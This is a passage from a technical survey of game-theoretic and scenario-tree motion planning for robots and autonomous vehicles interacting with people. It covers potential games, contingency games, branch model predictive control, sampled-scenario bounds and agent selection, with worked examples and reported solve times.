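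This approach can underestimate the danger because the inner search may miss the worst response. The computer also tests each change to the robot's plan against the response it found for the previous plan, so a change can look good only because the simulated person hasn't adapted to it yet. Longer searches reduce both errors but take more time, because each random change requires a new simulation of the whole interaction.

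A designer can limit how far a person's modelled actions may depart from a predicted path. In simulations with one to ten people, a wider limit led to fewer collisions and longer routes.

Christie and Losey compared their Monte Carlo method with two linear-quadratic solvers in 100 simulated runs of each task. When the task was linear-quadratic, all the methods reached similar costs. In a driving task and a task where two robot arms shared a workspace, the Monte Carlo method reached lower costs and took the least time. Computing the exact solution for the driving task took more than an hour.

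They also ran a study in which 24 people walked around a room collecting Lego bricks for a tower while a small drone circled the same space. Each person spent five minutes with the Monte Carlo method and five with the iterative solver. With the Monte Carlo method, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often, even though it completed at least as many laps, and people rated it as safer and more attentive. This is good evidence that the method improves on the iterative solver in practice, but the study barely tests the worst case because people weren't trying to hit the drone.

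### Potential games

In a potential game, one shared function, P, tracks every agent's incentives. When one agent changes its plan and the others keep theirs, P changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost:

P(new plan, others) − P(old plan, others) = Jᵢ(new plan, others) − Jᵢ(old plan, others)

A joint plan that minimises P is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because any change to one agent's plan that lowered that agent's cost would also lower P. The computer can then solve one optimisation problem instead of a set of linked problems, one for each agent.

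The narrow road from the previous section is an example. If the robot shifts by *a* metres and the other car by *b*, they are s = 1 − *a* − *b* metres short of the room they need. With a penalty of 10 on the squared shortfall, their costs are

J(robot) = a² + 10s²

J(other) = b² + 10s²

and the shared function is

P = a² + b² + 10s²

If the robot changes *a*, the b² term stays the same, so P and the robot's cost change by the same amount. The same holds for the other car. Minimising P therefore gives the equilibrium found earlier, in which each car shifts 0.476 m. P counts the shared penalty once, while the sum of the two costs counts it twice. Minimising the sum would give 0.488 m each and halve the shortfall, but each car could then lower its own cost by shifting slightly less.

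This works because both cars put the same weight on the shortfall. Suppose the other driver is aggressive and uses a weight of 1 instead of 10. In the true equilibrium, the robot would shift 0.83 m and the other car 0.08 m. A robot that still used the symmetric model would shift 0.476 m and forecast a shortfall of 5 cm. The other driver would shift only 0.26 m, so the actual shortfall would be 26 cm.

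If the robot knows the driver's weight, it can make the two shortfall terms match again by multiplying that driver's whole cost by 10, which doesn't change the driver's choices. Some researchers use weighted potential games of this kind to relax the symmetry requirement.

Rescaling can't fix every difference. A courteous driver might want 1.2 m of extra room when the robot needs only 1 m. The driver shifts 1.09 m, and the robot can stay where it is. At that point, the driver's cost still depends on how close they are but the robot's doesn't, so no rescaling can make the two match. A robot using the symmetric model would move aside unnecessarily.

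Designers can also leave closeness out of the costs and impose a minimum distance as a shared constraint, as Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026) do in *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*. P is then the sum of the agents' own costs. On the narrow road, minimising P selects the even division of the metre, but an aggressive driver may well choose a different one.

These optimisations usually return open-loop plans, with the drawbacks described earlier.

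### Splitting the work between processors

A potential game still becomes slow to solve with many players, because a standard solver's time grows with the cube of their number. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) faces this problem because it treats each of a driver's possible intentions as a separate player. One robot and two drivers, each driver with 12 possible intentions, make 25 players. The shared function weights each player's terms by the probability of the intentions involved.

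The solver uses a form of consensus splitting. It gives each player its own process, which plans that player's path using the latest estimates of its interactions with the others. The processes then exchange estimates, adjust them where they disagree, and plan again. The proof that this method converges requires convex costs and constraints, which real cars don't have, so the solver makes a convex approximation around the current paths, runs up to three rounds of exchange, and makes a new approximation. The proof shows that the method converges on each approximation if the exchanges continue long enough, but it doesn't show that the whole procedure converges.

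Huang and colleagues compared this with the iterative linear-quadratic solver at a simulated intersection with three cars and five players. The iterative solver took 254 seconds and ended at a very poor solution, with a total cost of about 35,000. The new method took 0.055 seconds and reached a total cost of 920. It took 0.336 seconds in a single process, so parallel processing made it only about six times faster. The remaining factor of about 750 comes from reformulating the game and from differences between the two programs.

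In 500 simulated encounters at an intersection, planning for every intention instead of only the most likely one increased the average closest distance from 2.4 m to 2.8 m. The simulated drivers knew everyone's intentions and followed an equilibrium, so this was a favourable test. The splitting can also handle the branches of a scenario tree.

### Splitting shared interests from competing ones

Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, keep the original game but use the fact that many games are close to potential games. Their solver is a variant of Newton's method. At an equilibrium without constraints, no agent can lower its cost by a small change, so the slope of each agent's cost with respect to its own plan is zero. Newton's method treats these conditions, together with the dynamics and collision constraints, as one large system of equations. At each step, it solves

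M Δ = −R

where R measures how far the current plans are from satisfying the equations, M describes how R changes with the plans, and Δ is the correction.

In a potential game, M is symmetric, because each agent's plan affects the others' incentives as much as theirs affect its own. Zhang and colleagues split M into a symmetric part S, which represents shared interests, and a remainder A, which represents competing ones. They prepare S once per Newton step so that the computer can solve equations with it quickly, and then repeat

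S Δ(new) = −R − A Δ(old)

until Δ stops changing. The repetition converges to the exact Newton correction if the competing part is small enough. Technically, every eigenvalue of S⁻¹A must be smaller than 1 in size, and the largest sets how quickly the error shrinks.

On the narrow road, if the robot's weight on the shortfall is 10 and the other driver's is 8, the largest eigenvalue has magnitude 0.24, so a few rounds are enough. If the other driver's weight is 1, the magnitude is 1.57 and the error grows. Rescaling that driver's cost function fixes this example, but it wouldn't fix a game in which one car tries to get close and the other tries to get away.

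In the researchers' simulations, the largest eigenvalue averaged 0.00000004 for merging and 0.0002 for racing. These figures describe the researchers' cost functions, which gave little reward for staying ahead. They don't show how closely real drivers' interests align.

The solver planned 20 steps ahead for eight miniature race cars on a crowded track, consistently in under 200 ms. The cars overtook and blocked one another without breaking the safety distance. One solver planned for all eight, so they always followed the same equilibrium.

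### Searching over different ways to pass

The solvers above improve a plan by small steps, so they rarely switch from passing on the left to passing on the right. Engle and colleagues avoid this problem by searching over joint paths built from a set of one-second manoeuvres. After each extension, an inner search checks whether each robot in turn has a better path while the others' paths stay fixed. If it finds one, the solver discards the joint path and all its possible extensions.

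The search can safely discard the later part because a deviation has to end in the same state at the same time as the original path. If a robot could improve the first three seconds of a path in this way, it could then continue as before, so the longer path can't be an equilibrium either. The search finds the best equilibrium under whatever overall objective the designer chooses, but only among those that can be built from the menu of manoeuvres.

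Imran and colleagues combine a search with a potential game. Their planner first lists different ways for each agent to reach its goal, according to which side it passes each of the others. Each way is a homotopy class, a group of paths that can be bent into one another without crossing an obstacle. The planner keeps the shortest path in each class and forms every combination of these paths across the agents, which came to 270 combinations in one example with five agents.

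The solver then uses a quick score for length, smoothness and crowding to pick the most promising combinations. It optimises a potential game for each, with constraints that keep every agent on its chosen side. It selects the result with the lowest objective value, including a penalty for switching sides between cycles. The solver has to try several combinations because the quick score is imperfect. In 100 simulations with three agents, the score always ranked the best combination in the top three. With five agents, it sometimes ranked the best combination as low as 22nd.

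In another 100 three-agent simulations, the robots kept an average minimum distance of 2.5 m, compared with 2.1 m for a potential game without the search. They also finished 9% sooner, although their paths were 3% longer.

The search becomes the bottleneck as the number of agents grows. With six agents, optimising the game took 183 ms, but listing the paths took 337 ms and scoring the combinations took 624 ms.

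### Measured times

| Solver | Agents | Time | Horizon and computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative linear-quadratic, in Huang and colleagues' test | 3 (5 players) | 254 s | Server with two Xeon Gold 6348 processors |
| Consensus splitting, Huang and colleagues | 3 (5 players) | 55 ms | Same server, one process per player |
| Consensus splitting, Huang and colleagues | 3 (25 players) | 182 ms | Same server, one process per player |
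| Homotopy-guided game, Imran and colleagues | 3 | 22 ms | 40 steps (4 s) |
| Homotopy-guided game, Imran and colleagues | 4 | 44 ms | 40 steps (4 s) |
| Homotopy-guided game, Imran and colleagues | 5 | 168 ms | 40 steps (4 s) |
| Homotopy-guided game, Imran and colleagues | 6 | 1,144 ms | 40 steps (4 s) |
| PDO-Split, Zhang and colleagues | 8 | Under 200 ms | 20 steps; their separate benchmarks used one thread of a desktop i7-7700K |
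| Nested search, Engle and colleagues | 2 | 3.3 s | Open map, goals 7 m away; i9-14900HX laptop |
| Nested search, Engle and colleagues | 3 | 396 s | Open map, goals 7 m away; i9-14900HX laptop |

These times are not a sound basis for ranking the solvers, because run time can depend more on the problem and the implementation than on the method. The iterative solver ran in real time on its developers' three-player examples but took more than four minutes in Huang and colleagues' test.

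Solve time also depends heavily on where the agents start and how far away their goals are. PDO-Split was slower in its benchmarks than on the track because the benchmarks started the cars very close together. The nested search for three robots on the open map took only 16 seconds when the goals were 13 m away instead of 7 m.

The times also cover different amounts of work. Imran and colleagues' 22 ms is for a version that improves each candidate plan only once per cycle. Letting the optimiser converge raises the total to 44 ms. Engle and colleagues' time excludes building the menu of manoeuvres, which took several hours for one of their maps, although a robot can reuse the menu.

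Averages can also hide slow cycles. With six agents, the homotopy-guided solver's time had a standard deviation of 2,046 ms, well above its mean. At 8 m/s, a car travels 9 m during a cycle of average length and about 25 m during one that is one standard deviation longer. A safety engineer therefore also needs to know the longest time the solver might take.

### What a local solution means for safety

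A solver that fails to converge leaves the robot without a new forecast. Imran and colleagues had two robots cross paths with a person who moved unpredictably. The potential-game solver without the search crashed, while their own solver found another route. This was a single staged scenario, but it shows that a solver can fail just when someone stops behaving as the game assumes. The robot can at least detect a solver crash and switch to its fallback policy.

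Convergence to the wrong answer is harder to detect. Newton-type methods look for plans where every slope is zero, but a very bad plan can also meet that condition. In the earlier example, driving straight at the pedestrian has zero slope because moving very slightly left or right makes almost no difference. A solver that checks only the slopes could accept that plan.

Even a genuine local equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes. Engle and colleagues give an example in which a local solver predicts that one car will stay behind another, while their wider search finds an equilibrium in which it overtakes. If the robot is the car in front, the local forecast won't warn it that it may be overtaken.

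People may also follow a different equilibrium from the one the solver found. Engle and colleagues suggest that such mismatches could help explain crashes in which a driver misjudges another's path or speed, a factor in about 11% of fatal crashes in Britain. This is speculative, because a driver can misjudge a car's speed without playing any particular equilibrium.

Faster solvers make it easier to look for alternative equilibria. If one solution takes 20 ms, the computer can solve from five different starting guesses in a tenth of a second. The robot still has to choose its next action before it knows which equilibrium the other drivers are following.

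## Scenario trees and sampled futures

A robot that doesn't know what other drivers will do can prepare for several possibilities at once and choose between them when it has seen more. Each possibility, or scenario, is one complete assumption about what the other agents want or will do. A scenario tree treats the scenarios as branches of a single plan, while sampling methods draw them at random, often thousands of them, and feed them into an optimisation.

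Test engineers also use "scenario" for a situation they run before deployment, such as a simulated car cutting in at a given speed. The nuPlan scenes described earlier are scenarios in this sense. These tests show how a finished planner behaves in situations somebody chose to include. The robot doesn't run them while it drives, so they add no computation to its forecast.

### Building a tree

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s towards a crossing 20 m ahead, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The car can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its planner builds a tree as follows:

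1. List the scenarios. Here she either waits or crosses.
2. Estimate when the car will be able to tell them apart. This is the branching time, say one second from now.
3. Use one set of actions up to the branching time, and a separate set for each scenario after it.
4. Require every branch to stay out of the failure set, and pick the actions with the lowest average cost, weighting each branch by its probability.
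5. Carry out the first action, look again, and build a new tree.

A single plan that is safe in both scenarios has to stop the car whether or not she crosses, so it brakes at a steady 1.6 m/s² from the start. With the tree, the car can hold its speed for the first second. It then has 12 m left and needs 6.4 m to stop, so it can still stop in time if she crosses, and it loses no time if she waits. Planning with such a tree at every step is called branch model predictive control, or contingency planning.

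Zheng and colleagues write the problem as an optimisation over all branches b, with weights w:

minimise Σ_b w_b Σ_t cost(x_b(t), u_b(t))

subject to u_b(t) = u_c(t) for any two branches b and c, at every t before τ(b, c)

Here τ(b, c) is the time at which the robot can first tell the two branches apart. The condition, called non-anticipativity, stops the robot from acting on information it doesn't have yet. Without it, the computer would find the best plan for each scenario separately, which is to hold speed if she waits and to brake gently from the start if she crosses. But the car has to send one command to its brakes now. Averaging the plans doesn't solve this, because if one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right, their average hits the obstacle.

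The weights affect only the objective function. A branch with a weight of 0.01 hardly changes the average, but the plan still has to be safe in it. The tree doesn't cover what happens after its horizon, so Zheng and colleagues recommend that every branch end in a state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still before the crossing.

### Choosing the branching time

The later the branches separate, the more cautious the shared part has to be. The table gives the minimum steady braking that keeps the car able to stop before the crossing, if it can brake at 5 m/s² once it detects that she is crossing.

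| Branching time | Braking before it | Speed at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | None | 8 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.48 m/s² | 7.0 m/s |
| 3 s | 1.28 m/s² | 4.2 m/s |
| Never | 1.6 m/s² | The car stops |

An early branching time lets the car keep its speed but relies on information that may not arrive in time. Suppose the pedestrian is still hesitating after one second. If the planner keeps both branches and builds a new tree, the car can still stop, but it must brake at 2.7 m/s² instead of 1.6 m/s², which is less comfortable. The wrong estimate of the branching time becomes dangerous if the planner deletes the branch in which she crosses just because that time has come.

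Zheng and colleagues describe several ways to set the branching time automatically. Some planners branch when the robot's paths for the different scenarios would move a set distance apart, or when the predictions for the other agents become statistically distinct. Both rules are quick to compute but depend on a hand-tuned threshold. Others use reachability analysis to find the last moment at which every branch still has a safe continuation. For the car holding 8 m/s, that moment comes after 1.7 seconds. Still others let the optimiser choose the time along with the path, which takes more computation.

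If the branching time is always one step away and one branch is the fallback policy, the safety check is the same as in the filter described at the start.

### Branches that include responses

In many scenario trees, the other agents follow a fixed path in each branch, as in the predict-then-plan forecasts described earlier. Zheng and colleagues call this passive contingency planning. In an active tree, both the paths and their probabilities can depend on what the robot does.

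In *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) built an active tree for an 18 m lorry that has to move into a gap in the next lane. A driver in that lane can either brake or keep to a set speed. Each choice is a rule that sets the driver's acceleration from the current traffic, so the driver's path in either branch depends on where the lorry goes. The probability of each choice also depends on the positions of both vehicles. In the simulated driver model, if the lorry is 12 m ahead and in the centre of its own lane, the driver chooses to brake about 10% of the time. If the lorry edges 1.5 m towards the driver's lane, this rises to 33%.

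The planner therefore has a reason to edge over, as human drivers do, but it has to recalculate the other driver's motion and the branch probabilities for every candidate plan. A model that overstates how readily people yield will also make the robot push in too often. Börve and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilistic guarantees no longer hold when the planner learns the probabilities from data.

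Their planner can also accept a small risk instead of requiring safety in every branch. They tested this at a simulated crossing with no priority rules, using a 5% limit on the probability of coming closer than a minimum distance. When the plan had to be safe in every branch, the lorry never went first. When the limit applied to the whole plan, the lorry went first in 48% of runs and came too close in 1.7%. When it applied to each time step separately, these figures rose to 50% and 4.9%. A 5% limit on each of seven steps could in principle allow a total risk of up to 35%, so designers need to specify which period the limit covers. The planner used the simulated driver's true probabilities in this test, and a 5% limit would be far too loose for a real road.

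In the lane-change test, where the planner had to learn the probabilities, it completed 77 or 78 of 100 lane changes with these two kinds of limit, and 69 when it had to be safe in every branch. No version caused a collision.

### Counting the branches

If each of n agents has m possible behaviours and can choose again at each of k branching times, the tree has m^(nk) scenarios. With three agents and three behaviours each, there are 27 scenarios after one branching time, 729 after two and 19,683 after three. A fourth agent raises these numbers to 81, 6,561 and 531,441.

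These counts rely on a few behaviours standing for everything a person might do. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman estimates how many sampled paths a planner would need to cover the joint motion of a crowd without that simplification. For n agents over T steps, the number grows as 2^(2nT), equivalent to four options per agent per step. Three people over ten steps give 2^60, or about 10^18. At a billion samples per second, drawing that many would take about 37 years, though the formula gives a rate of growth rather than an exact count.

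Planners can reduce the number by sampling only within the free space between people. Trautman warns that this is unsafe if the planner bases the free space on people's current positions, because somebody may be about to walk into it. He instead represents each way of passing a person, on the left or on the right, by a Gaussian process that covers a family of similar paths. For n people there are then 2^n combinations, or eight for three people, however many steps the forecast covers.

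### Sampled scenarios

A planner can also draw complete futures at random from a probability model and look for one plan that is safe in all of them. Suppose the designer wants the plan to fail in at most a fraction ε of all possible futures. A standard result from optimisation theory, known as the scenario approach, gives a sufficient number of samples:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

Here d is the number of decision variables in the plan, and β is the accepted probability that the sample is too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. A plan with 20 steps and two controls per step has d = 40. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6, the formula gives 200 × (13.8 + 40), which rounds up to 10,764 samples. For ε = 10^-6, it gives about 108 million.

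The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so planning around ten pedestrians takes no more samples than planning around one, although each sample takes longer to simulate. This is because, in a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the samples determine the best plan. Deleting the others wouldn't change the plan, so a new sample is unlikely to rule it out.

The bound requires the problem to be convex, so any blend of two plans that are safe in a given future must also be safe in it. Collision avoidance breaks this condition, because blending a path on the left of a pedestrian with one on the right gives a path through the pedestrian. A designer can avoid this by choosing the side in advance, if the remaining problem is convex. The computer can also solve one problem for each side and keep the better plan. Splitting β between the two problems raises the number of samples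 only to 10,902, but the number of problems doubles with every additional person the robot must pass.

A fixed plan that must suit every sample is also cautious, for the same reason as the car that never branches. Letting the plan branch adds variables. If the 20-step plan splits into 27 branches after five steps, d rises from 40 to 820 and the bound to 166,764 samples.

A more basic problem is that the bound assumes the samples come from the same probability distribution whatever plan the optimiser picks. If people respond to the plan, changing it also changes that distribution, which is the shift discussed earlier.

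One repair is to sample only things that the plan can't change, such as each person's reaction time and patience, and then simulate how a person with those traits would respond to each candidate plan. The samples stay valid if the response model is right. But each person's path now depends on the robot's plan, usually non-linearly, so the convexity condition tends to fail even after the robot has chosen a side. Drawing more samples also can't correct a wrong response model.

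### Contingency games

In a contingency game, every branch is itself a game. Each scenario θ fixes what the other agents want, and in that branch they minimise their own costs in response to the robot. The robot minimises its average cost over the scenarios, using its belief b(θ), the probability it assigns to each one:

minimise Σ_θ b(θ) J(robot's plan in θ, others' plans in θ)

The robot's actions must be the same in all scenarios until the branching time. At the merge, one branch might contain a patient driver, whose best response to the robot going is to brake, and another a driver in a hurry, whose best response is to close the gap. The robot looks for a first move that leaves it a good reply to either driver.

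Because all the games share their first segment, the computer can't solve them one at a time. With three agents, four scenarios and 36 steps, it has to find 432 agent actions that fit together, four times as many as in a single game.

Earlier versions had only one branching time, although a robot often learns about a nearby person before a distant one. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, September 2026) allows several. If a robot meets two people in turn, and each may do one of two things, it uses one plan for all four scenarios until it can tell what the first person is doing. It then has two plans, each covering both options for the second person, and these split again later. With a single branching time, the planner must either assume too early that it can tell what the second person is doing or ignore what it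 has learned about the first.

The solver uses the consensus splitting from the previous section, but splits the work by scenario and averages the robot's actions separately for each shared segment.

Lechardoy and colleagues compared the two designs in 100 randomised interactions with two simulated people. A run succeeded if the robot passed both people in time and kept a minimum distance. The success rate was 66% with one branching time and 94% with several. Both designs succeeded in 62 runs, while 32 runs succeeded only with the multi-branch design and four only with the other. In the 62 shared successes, the multi-branch design had a 15% lower cost and smoother movements.

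Mean solve time fell from 1.72 s to 0.46 s per planning step, even though the plan has a more complicated structure. Both versions could use up to eight rounds of averaging. The researchers don't isolate the cause of the speedup, but plausibly the games are easier to reconcile when they have to agree over a shorter period. Each simulation step lasted 0.2 s, so even the faster version took more than twice that long to plan one.

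In some of the six failures, the robot slowed too much and got stuck. In others, the solver had not converged when the robot was close to the minimum distance, and the robot then came closer than allowed. The method doesn't guarantee that its answer is an equilibrium. The simulated people also always had one of the intentions on the robot's list, but real people may not.

The team also tried one motorway overtaking manoeuvre among four other vehicles. Each vehicle had two possible intentions, giving 16 scenarios. The robot completed the manoeuvre safely, with a median solve time of 2.14 s. The version with one branching time didn't finish it within the simulated period.

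*Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) speeds up the calculation by replacing hard constraints with penalties, which removes many of the variables that other solvers need. For a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, planning 30 steps took 8 ms on average, compared with 1.7 s and 1.9 s for two established solvers. The paths were close to the reference solution but not identical, and the required distance needs a buffer, as in the narrow-road example.

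The solver also ran 20 times a second on a small wheeled robot that was not allowed to share a region with another robot. Without the contingency game, the robot drove into the region and broke the rule when the other robot arrived. When the game was included, it anticipated the other robot's move and went elsewhere first.

### Faster tree solvers

If every branch contains a fixed prediction or response rule, only the robot is making decisions, so the tree is easier to solve than a game. The computer can use the linear-quadratic recursion described earlier, except that where branches meet, it adds their future costs before choosing the shared action. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of nodes, where a node is one time step in one branch or shared segment.

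Graphics processors (GPUs) can handle many branches at once, but this helps only when the tree is large. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (Zhang, Lin and Grammatico, 2025) compares two GPU solvers with a fast solver on an ordinary processor. With two branches, the GPU solvers took more than 6 and more than 17 times as long, mainly because of the time needed to move data and start each calculation. With more than 128 branches, one of the GPU solvers was up to 2.7 times faster than the solver on the ordinary processor. On a more powerful card, the other was faster from 16 branches upwards, by up to 2.8 times.

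Each step in a branch needs the result from the step after it, so adding processors doesn't speed up the calculation for a long branch. *Rake—Compress Riccati Recursions for Parallel Scenario-Tree Model Predictive Control* (Sousa-Pinto, 2026) removes most of this delay with two operations. A "rake" removes the end of a branch and adds its cost to the node before it. A "compress" removes a node in the middle of an unbranched stretch and joins the steps on either side into one. The computer can do many of these operations at once across the tree, so a chain of 4,096 nodes takes 13 stages instead of thousands.

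Sousa-Pinto tested the solver on a four-second driving problem with 13 branches. The car next to the robot may yield or merge, or the car in front may brake, and later branches cover an icy road or a cyclist. With 129 nodes, a full solution took 0.26 s on the GPU and 0.41 s on the CPU. With 8,185 nodes, it took 0.83 s and 12.2 s. The CPU had only two cores, so a better one would narrow the gap. The larger tree had the same 13 branches, divided into much finer time steps, so the test doesn't show how the solver performs with more behaviours. A tree with 2,044 nodes took 1.9 s on the GPU, longer than the one with 8,185, because the optimiser needed five times as many iterations to converge.

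| Solver | Problem | Time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several branching times, Lechardoy and colleagues | 3 agents, 4 scenarios | 0.46 s | 1.72 s with one branching time |
| Several branching times, Lechardoy and colleagues | 5 agents, 16 scenarios | 2.14 s (median) | Manoeuvre not finished with one branching time |
| Penalty-based game solver, Schweppe and Schmuck | Car and pedestrian, 30 steps | 8 ms | 1.7 s and 1.9 s with other solvers |
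| Penalty-based game solver, Schweppe and Schmuck | 3 cars merging, 30 steps | 39 ms | 0.41 s and 0.98 s with other solvers |
| GPU tree solver, Sousa-Pinto | 13 branches, 129 nodes | 0.26 s | 0.41 s on a two-core processor |
| GPU tree solver, Sousa-Pinto | 13 branches, 8,185 nodes | 0.83 s | 12.2 s on a two-core processor |

Zheng and colleagues report that some tree planners based on consensus splitting run in tens of milliseconds, including on real vehicles, but only for trees of limited size. A faster solver doesn't change how the tree grows. With three behaviours per agent and one branching time, a solver that is 15 times faster can handle two more agents in the same time, but only one more if there are two branching times.

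### Smaller trees

The most direct way to shrink a tree is to let the other agents change their minds less often. In Börve and colleagues' lane-change test, if one driver with two options could choose again at each of 15 steps, the tree would have 32,768 branches and 65,535 nodes. Their tree allows a choice only at the start and at step seven, so it has four branches and 47 nodes. Each step lasts 0.3 s, which puts the second choice at 2.1 s. If the driver starts to yield and changes their mind after one second, no branch contains that reversal. The robot can respond when it next replans, but the original plan may not have left it enough room.

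Designers can also merge scenarios. Schweppe and Schmuck combine intentions that lead to the same future behaviour, which loses nothing. Merging scenarios that are merely similar is riskier. If a pedestrian might cross at 1.2 or 1.8 m/s, a single branch at the average speed leaves out the faster crossing. A branch that covers the pedestrian's position at either speed is safe but makes the robot more cautious.

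The third option is to drop unlikely scenarios. Suppose each of three drivers does the expected thing 90% of the time and each of two unusual things 5% of the time. If the drivers act independently, the seven scenarios in which at most one driver does something unusual cover 97.2% of encounters, so the planner can keep those and drop the other 20. One of the dropped scenarios, in which two or three drivers do something unusual at once, will still occur about once in 36 encounters, and more often if the drivers react to the same event.

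Dropping a branch affects safety far more than its probability suggests. The plan has to be safe in every branch of the tree, even one with a weight of 0.001, but nothing in it protects against a branch that has been dropped. Some other planners have a similar gap. Schweppe and Schmuck's controller deletes nothing, but it applies certain avoidance rules only when its belief in the corresponding situation passes a threshold. Lechardoy and colleagues' robot picks one branch and discards the rest just before a branching time.

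A designer can reduce this risk by choosing branches for their danger as well as their probability. The computer plans with a small tree, simulates that plan against the scenarios it left out, and adds back any in which the robot fails. Simulating a finished plan takes far less computation than optimising over another branch. Simulating 20 steps of each of the 19,683 scenarios counted earlier takes about 400,000 one-step simulations, which a computer can run in parallel.

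This check still covers only behaviours that somebody has listed. A separate safety filter can cover some of the others, as with equilibrium forecasts, and Zheng and colleagues suggest running it more often than the tree planner.

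## Modelling fewer agents and fewer responses

A designer can also shrink the problem by leaving out some of the other agents or some of their possible responses. This can save far more time than a faster solver. But the robot has to choose what to leave out without solving the full problem, so it may omit an agent or response that would have changed its action.

### Choosing which agents to include

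The simplest rule is to keep the nearest few agents. Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues (2023), in *Local Non-Cooperative Games with Principled Player Selection for Scalable Motion Planning*, accept this rule for driving, where lanes and traffic rules usually make the nearest cars the most important ones, but doubt that it suits drones. One of their alternatives ranks agents with a barrier function, which combines the distance to an agent with how fast that distance is changing:

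score = rate of change of distance² + κ(distance² − R²)

Here R is the collision radius, and a lower score means a more urgent threat. Suppose one car follows the robot 10 m behind at the same speed, and another, 20 m ahead, approaches at a closing speed of 15 m/s. With R = 3 m and κ = 1, the car behind scores 91 and the oncoming car scores −209, so a planner that can include only one of them picks the oncoming car. With κ = 5, the scores are 455 and 1,355, and the planner picks the car behind. The designer therefore has to tune κ to the speeds and distances the robot will meet.

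Chahine and colleagues tested several rankings on simulated robots that moved to random positions on a crowded grid. Each robot's game included only one to four of the others. With nine robots, games with three others kept the robots about as far apart as the full nine-player game. With 25 robots, the nearest-neighbour rule performed poorly even with four others in the game. The best ranking was a barrier function that also included the agents' accelerations. But with only one other robot in each game, the closest pair still came almost 40% nearer than the distance at which the robots were supposed to start avoiding each other.

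In *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025), Qiu, Ouano and colleagues trained a neural network to use everyone's recent movements to choose which agents to model. In simulations with ten agents, it kept an average of 2.75, including the robot. The robot's closest approach to anyone averaged 0.50 m, compared with 0.57 m when it solved the game with all ten. A simple rule that kept every agent within 1.5 m of the robot used an average of 2.29 agents and gave 0.48 m. The 0.02 m difference between the network and the simple rule is smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so this test doesn't show that learning the selection makes the robot safer.

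Qiu and colleagues report the number of players instead of running times, because running times vary between computers. If solving time grows with the cube of the number of players, as they found for one solver, a ten-player game takes about 37 times as long to solve as a three-player game.

In their method, the smaller game has no term for the agents it leaves out, so nothing stops the plan from passing through one of them. The robot relies on selecting that agent at a later step, in time to avoid it. A safer version would keep the excluded agents as moving obstacles with fixed predicted paths. The forecast would then leave out only these agents' responses, and the extra collision checks would take little time.

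An agent that never comes near the robot can still affect what the robot should do. At an intersection, a car that would cross the robot's path may have to wait for another agent, which leaves the robot free to go. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, account for these indirect effects with an interaction graph. The first level contains agents whose paths cross the robot's path, the second contains agents whose paths cross those of the first level, and so on. The robot includes as many complete levels as its computer can process in time. In one example, a pedestrian and a car cross the robot's path, and two more agents cross that car's path. A computer that can solve a five-player game in 10 ms can include all four agents along with the robot.

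Liu and colleagues also merge agents on parallel paths, such as a group of pedestrians on a crossing, into one player. The pedestrian whose arrival time is closest to the robot's represents the group, on the expectation that a robot that avoids her will avoid the others too. This can fail if the robot changes speed. Suppose the robot will reach the crossing in 4 seconds, and two pedestrians will reach the robot's path in 3.5 and 5 seconds. The first pedestrian represents both. If the robot slows down to arrive a second later and pass well behind her, it will arrive at the same time as the second pedestrian.

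### Checking one neighbour at a time

Instead of dropping agents, a designer can solve a separate two-player game for each neighbour and require the robot's action to pass the safety check from each game. For a robot and three other cars, on a grid with 31 points per dimension, this takes three five-dimensional tables with 8.6 × 10^7 cells in total, compared with 2.4 × 10^19 cells for the joint game. If the other cars all have the same limits on speed and steering, the robot can use one table for all three.

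This can miss a danger that comes from two neighbours at once, as the earlier example with a car on each side showed. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, a short report on work in progress, found the same difficulty in a single lane. The robot had a safe set when the only other car was in front, but the safe set was empty once they added a hostile car behind.

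Their equations show why. The robot could accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s² and the human drivers at up to 1.5 m/s², assuming those are the units. The robot can therefore always out-brake the car in front and out-accelerate the car behind, so each two-car game has safe states. But nothing the robot does changes the distance between the two outer cars. Suppose all three are travelling at the same speed, with 20 m between the robot and each of the others. If the front car brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the rear car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the distance between them after t seconds is

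40 − 1.5t²

This reaches zero after about 5.2 seconds, even if we ignore the length of the cars. Braking keeps the robot safe from the front car but makes a collision with the rear car happen sooner, while accelerating does the opposite.

Researchers use the term "leaky corner" for states that pass every pairwise safety check but are jointly unsafe (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025, *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*). Finding these states without solving the joint game remains an open problem. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners have the same weakness because they assume that a conflict involves no more than two aircraft. Air traffic planning normally makes that assumption true by keeping other aircraft away. Similarly, Choi and colleagues use a learned policy to steer drones away from encounters with several others at once.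 If such an encounter occurs, a filter deals with the most urgent pair first.

Pairwise decisions can also be too cautious. Liu and colleagues describe planners that play a separate game against each neighbour and then take the most conservative answer. These games leave out the neighbours' effects on one another, so the robot may wait for a car that is waiting for another. If every car at an intersection plans this way, they may all yield.

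### Barrier constraints

A barrier constraint checks a pair with a formula instead of a table. If h is the pair's safety margin, such as the distance between them minus the distance they need, the constraint is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

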